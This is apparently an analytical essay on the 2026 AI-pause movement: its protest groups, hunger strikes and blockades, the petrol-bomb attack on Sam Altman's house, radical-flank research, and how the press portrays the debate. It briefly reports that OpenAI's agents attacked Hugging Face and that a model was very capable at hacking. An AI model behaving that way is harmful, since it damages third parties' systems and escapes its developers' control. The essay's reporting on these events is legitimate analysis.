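By December 2026, the radicals had won some support from politicians in the United States and Britain. Politicians from both American parties were discussing a ban on superintelligence, 125 British lawmakers had signed a statement, and members of both countries' legislatures had put forward bills. Neither country had passed a ban into law. Moderates could at least point to transparency laws in California and New York.

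It is also hard to tell how much of the attention the campaigners created. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes dozens of politicians calling for new rules after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Khanna's bill and the Assembly came within three weeks of that resignation. The resignation can't explain the first 100 British signatures, because ControlAI had them nine months earlier.

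Radicals reply that changing what politicians will discuss is already a result. No ban can pass while it lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support without seeming absurd. Mowshowitz suggested in September that this range was shifting. He wrote in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* that it no longer seemed so crazy to think a bill like the ban Sanders and Casar had proposed that week might pass, though amid so much other news he had to remind himself that they had proposed it.

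Shapira makes the same argument about a decision that no radical would have designed. In June 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable, apparently through export controls. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira thought the government had acted "like a clown show" and for bad motives, but he was pleased because nobody could still say it was unable to stop an AI model. Prakash Narayanan, one of the programme's hosts, worried that such arbitrary use of power would teach people in the industry to mistrust the government. By September Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, so the ban set a precedent for a brief interruption rather than a lasting halt.

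Even Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, now has to explain on television why he opposes a moratorium. But he controls what the House votes on, and the wider discussion has not eased his fear that a moratorium would help China. That discussion would matter more after a disaster, when leaders might want to act within days and would use whatever plan was ready. MIRI drafted its treaty partly for that situation, but also warns that checking compliance gets harder every year, as chips spread and training needs fewer of them.

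## Protest, civil disobedience and violence

Politicians are more likely to support a pause if voters seem to want one, and protesting outside an AI company's office is one way to show that they do. Radicals disagree about whether to go further. PauseAI allows only lawful protest, while Stop AI's members block doorways and accept arrest. Pull the Plug, a newer British group, interrupts industry events.

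### The groups and their rules

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* forbids threats, intimidation, name-calling, singling people out for ridicule and sharing anyone's private information.

In 2025 PauseAI received a grant from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid jobs. It had just over 600 members at the time and chapters in 13 countries. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run and has little money in reserve, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Coefficient Giving spent more than £100,000 a day on technical safety research in 2025.

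Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who met through PauseAI, set up Stop AI in San Francisco. Farahn Morgan (2026) reports in UnHerd that both wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI doesn't allow. Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence, and its members have blocked the entrances to office buildings. The group argues on its website that non-violent movements can succeed quickly when enough people take part, but it has struggled to recruit.

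Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. By October 2026 it had about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. An anonymous donor who works in the AI industry supports it, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva republished. Some of its activists came from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and one had glued herself to roads. That autumn she and three others planned to disrupt a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. At the dinner, members unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out of the door.

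Pull the Plug's demand is milder than its tactics. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies may develop AI, and an assembly could vote either to halt development or to continue it. PauseAI, by contrast, wants to stop the whole frontier industry but doesn't allow its volunteers to block doors.

Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer who is now PauseAI's chief executive, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to provoke "an immune response" from the public and give AI companies an excuse to call the whole movement criminal. Pull the Plug can point to an angry speech that one of its members made from a chair at a London AI conference in September 2026. A clip of it got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post picked it up. No lawful march against AI in London has directly reached nearly that many people. But a like takes no effort,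 and the number of likes doesn't show how many viewers the speech put off. PauseAI and Pull the Plug still work together on lawful marches, which both consider useful.

### How many people turn up

The largest of these marches with more than one crowd count took place in London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and other groups walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. They wanted the companies' chief executives to support a pause publicly, which PauseAI (2026) called a first step towards binding international rules. Some speakers talked about extinction, others about jobs, children or the power of large companies. One picture-book illustrator had made a flag calling AI "the thief of everything".

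The San Francisco march in March, where protesters asked company heads for a conditional pause, had a narrower audience. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, helped organise it. According to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a participant's account, the best speech came from Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a crowd that was mostly male and nearly all white, with signs that many passers-by wouldn't have understood, including a pun on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI.

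Before the February march, PauseAI UK's largest protest had attracted fewer than 50 people. The group marched again in November. By far the highest attendance figure for February comes from an Extinction Rebellion volunteer in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* is the source of the November figure.

| March | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
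|---|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | A few dozen | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 | 500 over the day, including an indoor assembly | Pull the Plug |
| London, February 2026 | "Thousands" | An Extinction Rebellion volunteer |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred | Transformer |
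| London, November 2026 | "Hundreds" | Yeni Şafak |

The best estimate of attendance in February is about 300, because an organiser and an outside reporter both gave that figure. Pull the Plug's total is compatible with that estimate, since people came and went during the day. The volunteer's claim of "thousands" is almost certainly wrong.

The November figure is too vague to show whether the movement grew. *One year of PauseAI UK* claims that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 in February would have grown to a little over 700 by 21 November. "Hundreds" could mean either 700 or 300, and by then AI had been in the news for months.

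Sign-ups are more impressive. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, more than 13 times the rate before the attack. These are apparently PauseAI's own figures. The group held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. In a post called *Crunch Time is Now*, Fournes urged supporters to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers, speaking out and protesting. Campaigners also gathered outside Downing Street and cited Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

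More than twice as many people volunteered in one week, across all of PauseAI's countries, as had marched in London in February. But filling in a form is much easier than giving up a Saturday, and the November march suggests that many of the new volunteers didn't turn up or lived elsewhere.

People also join for different reasons. When Joseph Miller, who left his doctoral research at Oxford to run PauseAI UK, handed out leaflets in Brixton, people told him about pupils who had stopped thinking for themselves and sloppy work at the office. Younger people were more likely to mention everyone dying. Opposition to data centres draws even more people. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity known for defending green-belt land, grew from 400 to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centres in the country. Those supporters could hold a much bigger march than PauseAI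 can, but many might be satisfied if a company built its data centre elsewhere.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, who was 45 and had recently left Stop AI amid internal disputes, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. In 2022 he had gone two weeks without food outside a Florida mayor's office to protest about climate change. This time he called on Anthropic's managers and staff to stop work at once and repair the harm they had done. A few days later Trazzi began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

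Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. Several news outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded. A hunger strike breaks no law and stops nobody from going to work, so it relies on embarrassing the company or moving onlookers. Companies that ignored the strikes were unlikely to be embarrassed into giving up the AI race. Six months later Trazzi helped to organise the San Francisco march, whose demand was much easier to meet.

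Blockades are harder to ignore, and the arrests that follow give protesters a chance to make their case in court. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage while Altman was speaking at an event in San Francisco and handed him a subpoena. Stop AI claimed responsibility. Several of its members, who faced trial for blocking the door of OpenAI's headquarters, wanted Altman to testify. The group hoped this would be the first trial in which "a jury of normal people are asked about the extinction threat". But the main question in such a trial is whether the defendants broke the law by blocking the door, and a judge can keep the jury from hearing much about AI.

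In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to the same headquarters. The Guardian believed she was the first anti-AI protester to be jailed for direct action. Supporters of civil disobedience would say that a campaigner who goes to jail for her beliefs is hard to dismiss as insincere, much like an employee who resigns over them.

Stop AI's members also disagreed about its message. The group used to display a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All". In autumn 2025 its members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who thought that people who get too frightened "just kind of shut down". The group began to talk about harms other than extinction. Kirchner apparently saw this as a retreat, and he stormed out of a planning meeting that November. By then, two of the people who had founded Stop AI because PauseAI was too cautious had quarrelled with the new group.

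### The attack on Altman's house

Someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco before dawn on 10 April 2026. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in and threatened to burn the building. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online that year about the existential risk from AI. As of April, no court had tested these allegations.

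Within two days, police arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

The petrol bomb caused trouble for PauseAI because Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over the previous couple of years. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Stop AI also condemned the attack, and both groups said the suspect had never been a member.

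Liron Shapira, himself a member of PauseAI, said the man was a member only in the sense that he had joined its Discord server. Anyone could join, so his presence there doesn't show that the organisation accepted him or knew much about him. Shapira also recalled, though not word for word, that some of the man's messages hinted at taking matters into his own hands and that others on the server firmly told him no. If Shapira's memory is right, PauseAI's volunteers did what their rules required. They may also have seen a warning sign, although such threats are common online and hard to tell from bluster.

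### Whether warnings invite violence

Within days of the attack, people were arguing again about Yudkowsky's 2023 *Time* article. When it came out, the investor Marc Andreessen had singled out the word "airstrikes" and declared the movement violent. Shapira invited Steven Balik, a short seller with a large online following, to debate whether Yudkowsky was partly to blame for the attack. Balik said that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing" and called him a kind of terrorist, though he also thought most of what Yudkowsky said was empty talk. Shapira answered that the article is about a treaty, that a treaty needs a way to deal with countries that break it, and that for many treaties the last resort is force.

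Shapira is right about the text, but critics can make a stronger case that doesn't rely on the word "airstrikes". If a young man believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone on Earth, he may decide that hurting one of them is the lesser evil, even if no one tells him to. Transformer compares this to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person but saves several others.

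One commenter under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a LessWrong post about a later quarrel, said that most people see no limit to what they would do about someone who was going to kill them. When campaigners say they are in that position but respond with leaflets and debates, listeners may decide that they don't believe their own warnings, a reaction the commenter had seen. But if the campaigners sounded ready to do anything, their critics would call them dangerous.

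Campaigners can reply that violence doesn't follow even from their most frightening premise. If superintelligence would kill everyone whichever company built it, attacking one executive would not reduce the danger, and it would turn the public and politicians against the people asking for a treaty. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that attacks like those on Altman run against the group's objectives and that, "more to the point, they are morally wrong". The moral objection matters because someone who opposed violence only because it fails might change his mind if he thought he had found a case where it would work.

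Warnings may still push some people towards violence. A prediction of extinction probably influenced whoever wrote the posts and manifesto that the police attribute to Moreno-Gama. But warning people about a danger is different from telling them to attack somebody, and the objection to such warnings would also apply to any scientist who announced that a company was putting millions of lives at risk. Critics can reasonably ask campaigners to say clearly and often what they reject, and PauseAI has done so.

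Other attacks had little to do with extinction. In the same month as the petrol bomb, someone fired into the home of a politician in Indianapolis in protest at plans for a data centre. Far-left and anarchist groups have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. In September vandals smashed windows and left graffiti about burning data centres at Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montréal, even though Bengio has himself warned about the dangers of superintelligence.

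Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, expects anti-AI violence to become more prominent. He thinks more people could be drawn to it if governments keep ignoring demands for accountability and democratic control of AI. Safety insiders quickly condemned the attack on Altman's house, while many people on Reddit and Instagram joked about it or offered to help with bail. Writing about the attack, the magazine Transformer suggests that a small technical community warned about AI before it had built a broad movement in which frightened people could do something useful.

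Lubrano and Transformer argue that lawful protest groups make violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do. This evidently doesn't work for everyone, since the man accused of the most notorious attack had been in touch with such a group for a couple of years.

### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

PauseAI's ideas about non-violence also contributed to a split. PauseAI is a confederation of groups, and Holly Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate body, as she reminded Shapira's listeners in the autumn of 2026. By then Fournes had emailed PauseAI's supporters to announce that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". Both organisations want a global pause, and the email was about how the American group's leaders behave. In it, Fournes welcomed American volunteers who wanted to keep working with the international group.

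Fournes accepted that campaigners should point out harmful actions, but condemned attacks on people's character. He argued that such attacks conflict with PauseAI's commitment to non-violence, both in principle and in their effects, and that the movement wouldn't win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". He also believed that the wider AI safety community was beginning to change its mind about a pause, and he wanted to make it easy for them to do so.

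Elmore takes a different position. In a post that one commenter quoted, she wrote, "It's wrong to have friends who have a stake in disempowering or destroying humanity." According to commenters on the email, she speaks this way because she thinks the situation is an emergency, polite criticism is easy to ignore, and an angry confrontation may start someone thinking. She also says that calling people out brings in donations and volunteers.

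Many readers who disliked her methods still thought the email's principle was wrong. Several objected that people judge character from actions, so a rule that allows criticism of actions but not character is hard to follow. Others thought it absurd to treat an insult as a kind of violence, and argued that a movement needs to be able to say that a particular executive can't be trusted. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that an organisation state only facts that anyone can check, such as a company's broken promise, and let individual members give their own opinions of the person who broke it.

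The angriest exchange was about Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including those who work on safety. One reader considered this an indirect call for state violence. Another replied that civilised countries use trials instead of violence, and that a court could apply existing laws against reckless endangerment. That reply seems right about ordinary trials, but Elmore had compared the defendants with Nazis and dismissed the objection that building superintelligence broke no law, so it is easy to see why some people heard a threat. A practical objection was that people are more likely to change sides if they have a safe way out, and the radicals' most useful recent ally had come from inside Anthropic.

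Yudkowsky, whom Elmore has also attacked, sided with the international group, though he didn't endorse all its reasons. He wrote that in its position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change his organisation's name. The shared name had made one person hesitate to join PauseAI UK, because Elmore's hostility seemed to represent all of PauseAI.

It may also have cost the groups money. According to one commenter, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to pay for advocacy or for anything resembling a call for violence, even a joke in which a fictional character advocates it. The commenter thought the refusal had made PauseAI's international leaders too anxious about offending donors. This is one person's account, but it would help explain why no PauseAI organisation appeared on the fund's list in 2025.

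## Whether radicals help or harm moderates

Elmore's critics inside PauseAI fear that she drives away people the movement needs. Many moderates fear the same about PauseAI and MIRI. An official who has watched protesters shouting outside OpenAI might refuse to meet anyone else who worries about AI, or might be relieved when the next visitor asks only for better testing.

If radicals help or harm moderates, that is a radical flank effect. The effect is positive when contrast with the radicals makes moderates seem milder than they would alone. For example, people who have heard about a group that blocks roads may find it easier to identify with and support one that drafts laws. A negative effect comes from association, when people assume the road-blockers are typical of the movement. They then think the group that drafts laws is more extreme than it is, and see a modest request as the first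 step towards something worse.

According to Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, whether a group counts as radical depends on how legitimate its aims, rhetoric and tactics seem to outside audiences. Rhetoric matters for AI because people can seem radical without breaking the law. Yudkowsky breaks no laws, but his prediction that everyone will die will strike many listeners as extreme before they learn what he wants done about it.

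### Experiments on other movements

Historical cases can't easily show which effect is stronger. Radicals may turn to disruption because a moderate rival is already winning, which would make them appear to have caused the rival's success. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided this problem in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* by inventing groups whose behaviour they could vary.

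They recruited 1,116 people online, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each person read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat lorries and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Another 1,656 people did the same with climate groups, where the radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year and the radical activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

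When another group used radical tactics, support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the second. Both gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. People also became more willing to sign the moderate climate group's petition or attend its events. The effect was about the same for supporters of both parties, and radical tactics didn't reduce support for broader goals such as climate policies.

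A radical aim had no clear effect on support for the moderate group. The table shows support for the moderate group under each version of the first group, along with the AI group that most resembles that version.

| First group's aim | First group's tactics | Closest AI group | Support for moderates, animal rights (7-point scale) | Support for moderates, climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
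| Moderate | Moderate | Encode | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical | Moderate | PauseAI | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate | Radical | Pull the Plug | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Radical | Stop AI | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The comparison with AI groups is loose, because neither Pull the Plug nor Stop AI throws stones or entrails at people. The row for PauseAI is the most useful, since most AI radicals differ from moderates in their demands, not their tactics. Moderates did slightly better beside a group with radical demands and moderate tactics than beside another moderate group, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could easily account for both differences. The contrast with PauseAI and MIRI therefore probably does little to help moderates. But the experiments give no reason to think that a radical demand, made lawfully, will reduce support for moderates.

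In the animal rights experiment, a radical aim reduced support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. The drop may be smaller for AI, because a ban on superintelligence would require a much smaller sacrifice from ordinary people than giving up meat does.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics mattered more than demands because the public trusts what activists do more than what they write in a mission statement. If so, a demand might have the same effect as a tactic if people mistake it for one, as Andreessen did when he called the movement violent because of Yudkowsky's article in *Time*.

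### A real protest and some conflicting results

In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied the climate group Just Stop Oil's week-long blockade of the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protest. Over two weeks, increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to greater identification with and support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

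Studying the response to a real blockade is more realistic than running an experiment in which people read about invented groups, but it provides weaker evidence of cause. Nobody could randomly assign people to hear about the blockade, and other climate news reached them in the same fortnight. The two organisations both opposed new oil and gas projects and differed mainly in tactics, so the study is more relevant to Pull the Plug than to MIRI.

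Friends of the Earth was also a household name, so people who disliked the blockade already knew of a more moderate group they could sympathise with. Moderate AI groups are much less familiar, and contrast with radicals can't help a group that nobody has heard of. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos and other content about AI safety, told Transformer that the public's usual response to the field is "Who are you guys?"

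Other experiments have given more mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed people fake newspaper articles about a protest movement. A radical flank raised support for the moderates among 485 readers of a story about sustainable food at a British university. Among 455 readers of a story about fracking in the United States, it lowered support for the radicals instead.

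In six earlier experiments with Chloe Kovacheff, Willer and Feinberg had found that extreme protest made people identify less with the protesters' causes, such as animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray paint put people off the activists without any sign of harm to the wider climate movement. This research fairly consistently finds that radical protest makes the activists less popular, but its findings on harm to their cause are mixed.

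### When association could win

None of these studies was about AI. In a closer test, people would read about a group that lawfully demands a ban and, some time later, say what they think of another group that wants outside audits. Simpson and colleagues warn that their participants encountered both groups in quick succession, which makes contrast more likely. Someone who reads about a protest in March and a testing bill in September may remember only that people who worry about AI seemed alarming.

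They also expect the effect to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the radicals and moderates are one group. The word "doomer" groups them together, and Mowshowitz thinks opponents have used the 2023 pause letter in the same way. The association is also partly true in AI. Radicals and moderates read the same forums, sometimes share donors and often know one another, so a hostile journalist has real connections to report.

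A moderate organisation could protect itself by publicly rejecting the radicals. The moderate groups in the experiments didn't do this, and Simpson and colleagues think that doing so would have strengthened the contrast between moderates and radicals. But many of an AI safety organisation's staff may want a pause, and an organisation that denounced the demand would find it harder to support later if the evidence of danger grew.

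The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people, while moderates mostly need to persuade officials and executives. An executive may accept an audit because he fears a ban, even if his opinion of the people who asked for the audit never changes. Surveys of the public would not measure this kind of influence.

### Whether to involve the public

Many moderates were wary of involving the public at all, even through polite campaigns. According to Transformer, the field long preferred to deal with researchers, executives and the policymakers it could reach directly. Its members feared that publicity about superintelligence would start a race to build it. They had some grounds for this fear, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, written as a warning, partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. They also feared that if they took up popular worries such as job losses, legislators would address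 those but not the risk of extinction.

Some moderates worry that campaigning to stop AI might lead the community to oppose useful alignment research, much as some environmentalists opposed nuclear power. Others fear that AI safety will become identified with one political party.

Keeping quiet also had drawbacks. On LessWrong, robo (2024) complained in *robo's Shortform* that the community had tried to stop people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, and had thought it gauche to ask governments to make it illegal. When the public proved fairly receptive to regulation, the community was unprepared. The writer feared it would be just as unprepared if 40 per cent of people came to believe that AI could take over. MIRI's draft treaty has since filled part of that gap.

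Discretion also did not keep the community out of politics. A former Biden official, quoted in Transformer from Politico, said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". McLean interviewed 17 experts, including Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo thought the field had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals at the expense of its public image.

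Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, responded to the moderates' fears in *Live disagreements with people around me*, published on 10 November 2026 (Grace, 2026). She had noticed that the sophisticated position among people around her was to worry about over-regulation. She thinks the harm from regulating too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little. She also thinks badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers a small harm too.

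She also doesn't expect a halt to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous either, although some people seem to regard the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one might awaken.

Her first argument is strong if the rules slow everyone, but a bad rule might slow only the most careful developers. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, repeats the objection that if leading companies pause, they lose the lead that lets them take precautions. A law that covered only some developers could have the same effect. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so waiting seems less dangerous to him than to Grace. The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says it has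 no influence on his views.

In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) replies to her second argument. The writer thinks recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once investors were scared off, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. But on the writer's own account, chips would keep improving in the meantime, so a restart would get cheaper every year, and even a long winter is not a permanent halt. The deeper disagreement is about values. The writer thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and someone who believes that will tolerate very little chance of a permanent halt.

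Rob Wiblin thinks the danger lies in leaving the public out. In 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, he argues that most people in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few treat it as a priority. He says politicians are especially afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. If AI became the country's top concern, he thinks the US government could stop the race fairly easily, because the race depends on so few experts and chip factories. He advises people to start by telling friends and family candidly what they fear, a much milder form of campaigning than a blockade.

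Grace's later *Memo* (2026) proposes a louder approach, in which members of a group called Firebell would endorse a statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency, and then spread the word. They might ring bells across a city at eight every evening, or outside a company's office when the company did something more dangerous. Grace wants a single simple statement so that the message doesn't drift. Like the 2023 extinction statement, the basic plan doesn't commit members to any particular policy, so a moderate could join. Firebell might still look like a radical flank because of its rhetoric, which Simpson's experiments didn't vary separately.

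The fear of polarisation is harder to answer. Simpson and colleagues found the same flank effect among Republicans and Democrats, even on climate, one of the most divisive issues in American politics. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether campaigning helped make climate divisive in the first place.

Some people have moved closer together by arguing in private. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it revised their statements in response to each other until both were ready to publish. By then each had persuaded the other on many points.

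### Who moved the company leaders

On a first reading, the events of 2026 support the positive effect, with radicals making a demand and the leaders of AI companies accepting a milder version within six months. In March protesters in San Francisco asked the heads of AI companies to commit to a conditional pause. In July employees of those companies asked for the means to slow down, in a letter that more than 1,300 people signed, according to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026). In September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman agreed.

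The theory would also predict Amodei's position. He offered to pace development but rejected a pause, which put him between the campaigners and people who want no limits. But an executive who had never heard of PauseAI could have reached the same position.

Several other causes were at work in those six months. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay appeared. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports a more cynical explanation, that company leaders want relief from enormous spending on a race none of them can win.

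Any of these might have led Amodei to write his essay even if there had been no protests. Some of them also strengthened the campaigns. PauseAI's sign-ups jumped after both the attack and Coxon's resignation. Because the same events alarmed executives and drew in protesters, executives' concern and support for the protests would tend to rise together even if neither affected the other.

Sometimes the influence ran from executives to campaigners. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that he was implicitly reacting to an unverified claim by an Anthropic mathematician, who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from Claude. Wang's post prompted new demands for government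 action, including a call from Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. The timing of these events is not enough to show that executives create radicals.

Comparing companies that faced protests with those that didn't wouldn't settle the matter either. The organisers of the March protest chose their targets partly by what the executives had already said, which is why they left out Google DeepMind. Internal messages from the weeks before Amodei's essay and interviews with the employees who signed the July letter would be better evidence. If the campaigns influenced company leaders, it may well have been through the staff, many of whom read the same forums as the campaigners and are very hard to replace.

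## How critics and the press see the division

Moderates can benefit from being contrasted with radicals only if outsiders can tell the two apart. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for slower development, three large news organisations published guides to the people arguing about AI. Each guide put at least one moderate and one radical in the same group.

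### Three maps of the debate

The New York Times sorted executives by how fast they want to develop AI and politicians by whether they want rules for it. An AFP article in The Standard described two opposed camps and a cautious middle group. Africanews ran the same article with a heading for each group. NPR's guide on Texas Public Radio, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, grouped people by what they believe and whom they associate with.

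| Map | Categories | Amodei | Hinton | Yudkowsky | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Executives: slow down, shifted, in the middle, speed up. Politicians: regulate, don't regulate | Slow down | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AFP, in Africanews | The doomers; build, build, build; proceeding with caution | Doomer | Doomer | Doomer | Absent |
| NPR, in Texas Public Radio | Effective accelerationists and the tech right; populist right; safetyists; effective altruists; AI ethics; AI as a normal technology | Effective altruist | Safetyist | Effective altruist | Their own category |

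AFP's map merges the two wings most completely. It labels both Amodei and Yudkowsky doomers, although Yudkowsky wants a worldwide shutdown that would close down Amodei's main business. AFP does distinguish them by their credentials and distance from the industry, with Amodei inside it and Yudkowsky, "a self-taught theorist", well outside. But a reader would not learn that Amodei wants slower development and Yudkowsky wants none. Amodei would probably reject the doomer label, since he often promotes the benefits of AI and believes that people can build it safely.

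NPR's categories are finer, but its guide doesn't apply them consistently. It says that effective altruists generally fund safety work, while safetyists do the research and publicly call for regulation. Yudkowsky is a safetyist by that test, because he writes and campaigns, and his institute, MIRI, is funded by other people's donations. His demand is also much closer to Hinton's than to Amodei's. The guide says that MIRI works on mathematical approaches to making AI safe, which was once a fair summary but leaves out its campaign for a halt. An NPR reporter had covered that campaign a year earlier, in a story carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that included MIRI's Nate Soares among the "AI Doomers" who wanted to slow or stop AI development.

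Amodei would also dispute his place in this division. NPR says only that people consider him aligned with effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that neither he nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

The New York Times comes closest to sorting people by what they want, though it includes no independent scientists or campaigners. Its labels are still quite imprecise. It places Demis Hassabis "in the middle", although he publicly backed Amodei's essay and had said in January that he would favour a pause if everyone joined. Amodei, who heads the "slow down" group, has since called a pause undesirable. Among the politicians, "regulate" covers both Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and John Thune, who told a reporter that he favoured a "light touch".

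### The charge that fear protects large companies

Accelerationists say that doomers are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, according to The Standard. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that small companies can't absorb the cost of safety rules. A company with billions in revenue can hire auditors and lawyers, so it may benefit from an expensive rule that keeps competitors out. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be seeking this advantage. About a year later, a new frontier model led officials to reconsider their contempt for AI safety, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

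The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, extends the charge to the radicals. It divides doomers into an ideological camp around effective altruism in the San Francisco Bay Area and a corporate camp that includes Amodei. The ideological camp wants AI stopped or, failing that, restricted to a few approved people under close supervision. The corporate camp says the danger is real but that its own network can manage it. The newsletter argues that both camps want the right people in charge, and that both threaten open-source developers and small companies. It grants that most doomers are sincere. This strengthens its case, because people who believe that only they can be trusted may defend a monopoly harder than people who just profit from one.

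Critics who don't want AI to go faster have made similar criticisms. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes public warnings about AI as cover for battles between factions, some worried about the far future and others seeking revenue or national security. It says their coded language and contradictory demands make sensible policy harder.

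Radicals can answer by pointing out that neither MIRI nor PauseAI would end up running anything under its own proposals. MIRI's draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge and stop Anthropic from training better models. PauseAI wants strong democratic control even over a safe superintelligence. But MIRI's treaty would suit today's leading companies in one respect, because it would let them keep selling their existing models while forbidding newcomers to train anything as powerful.

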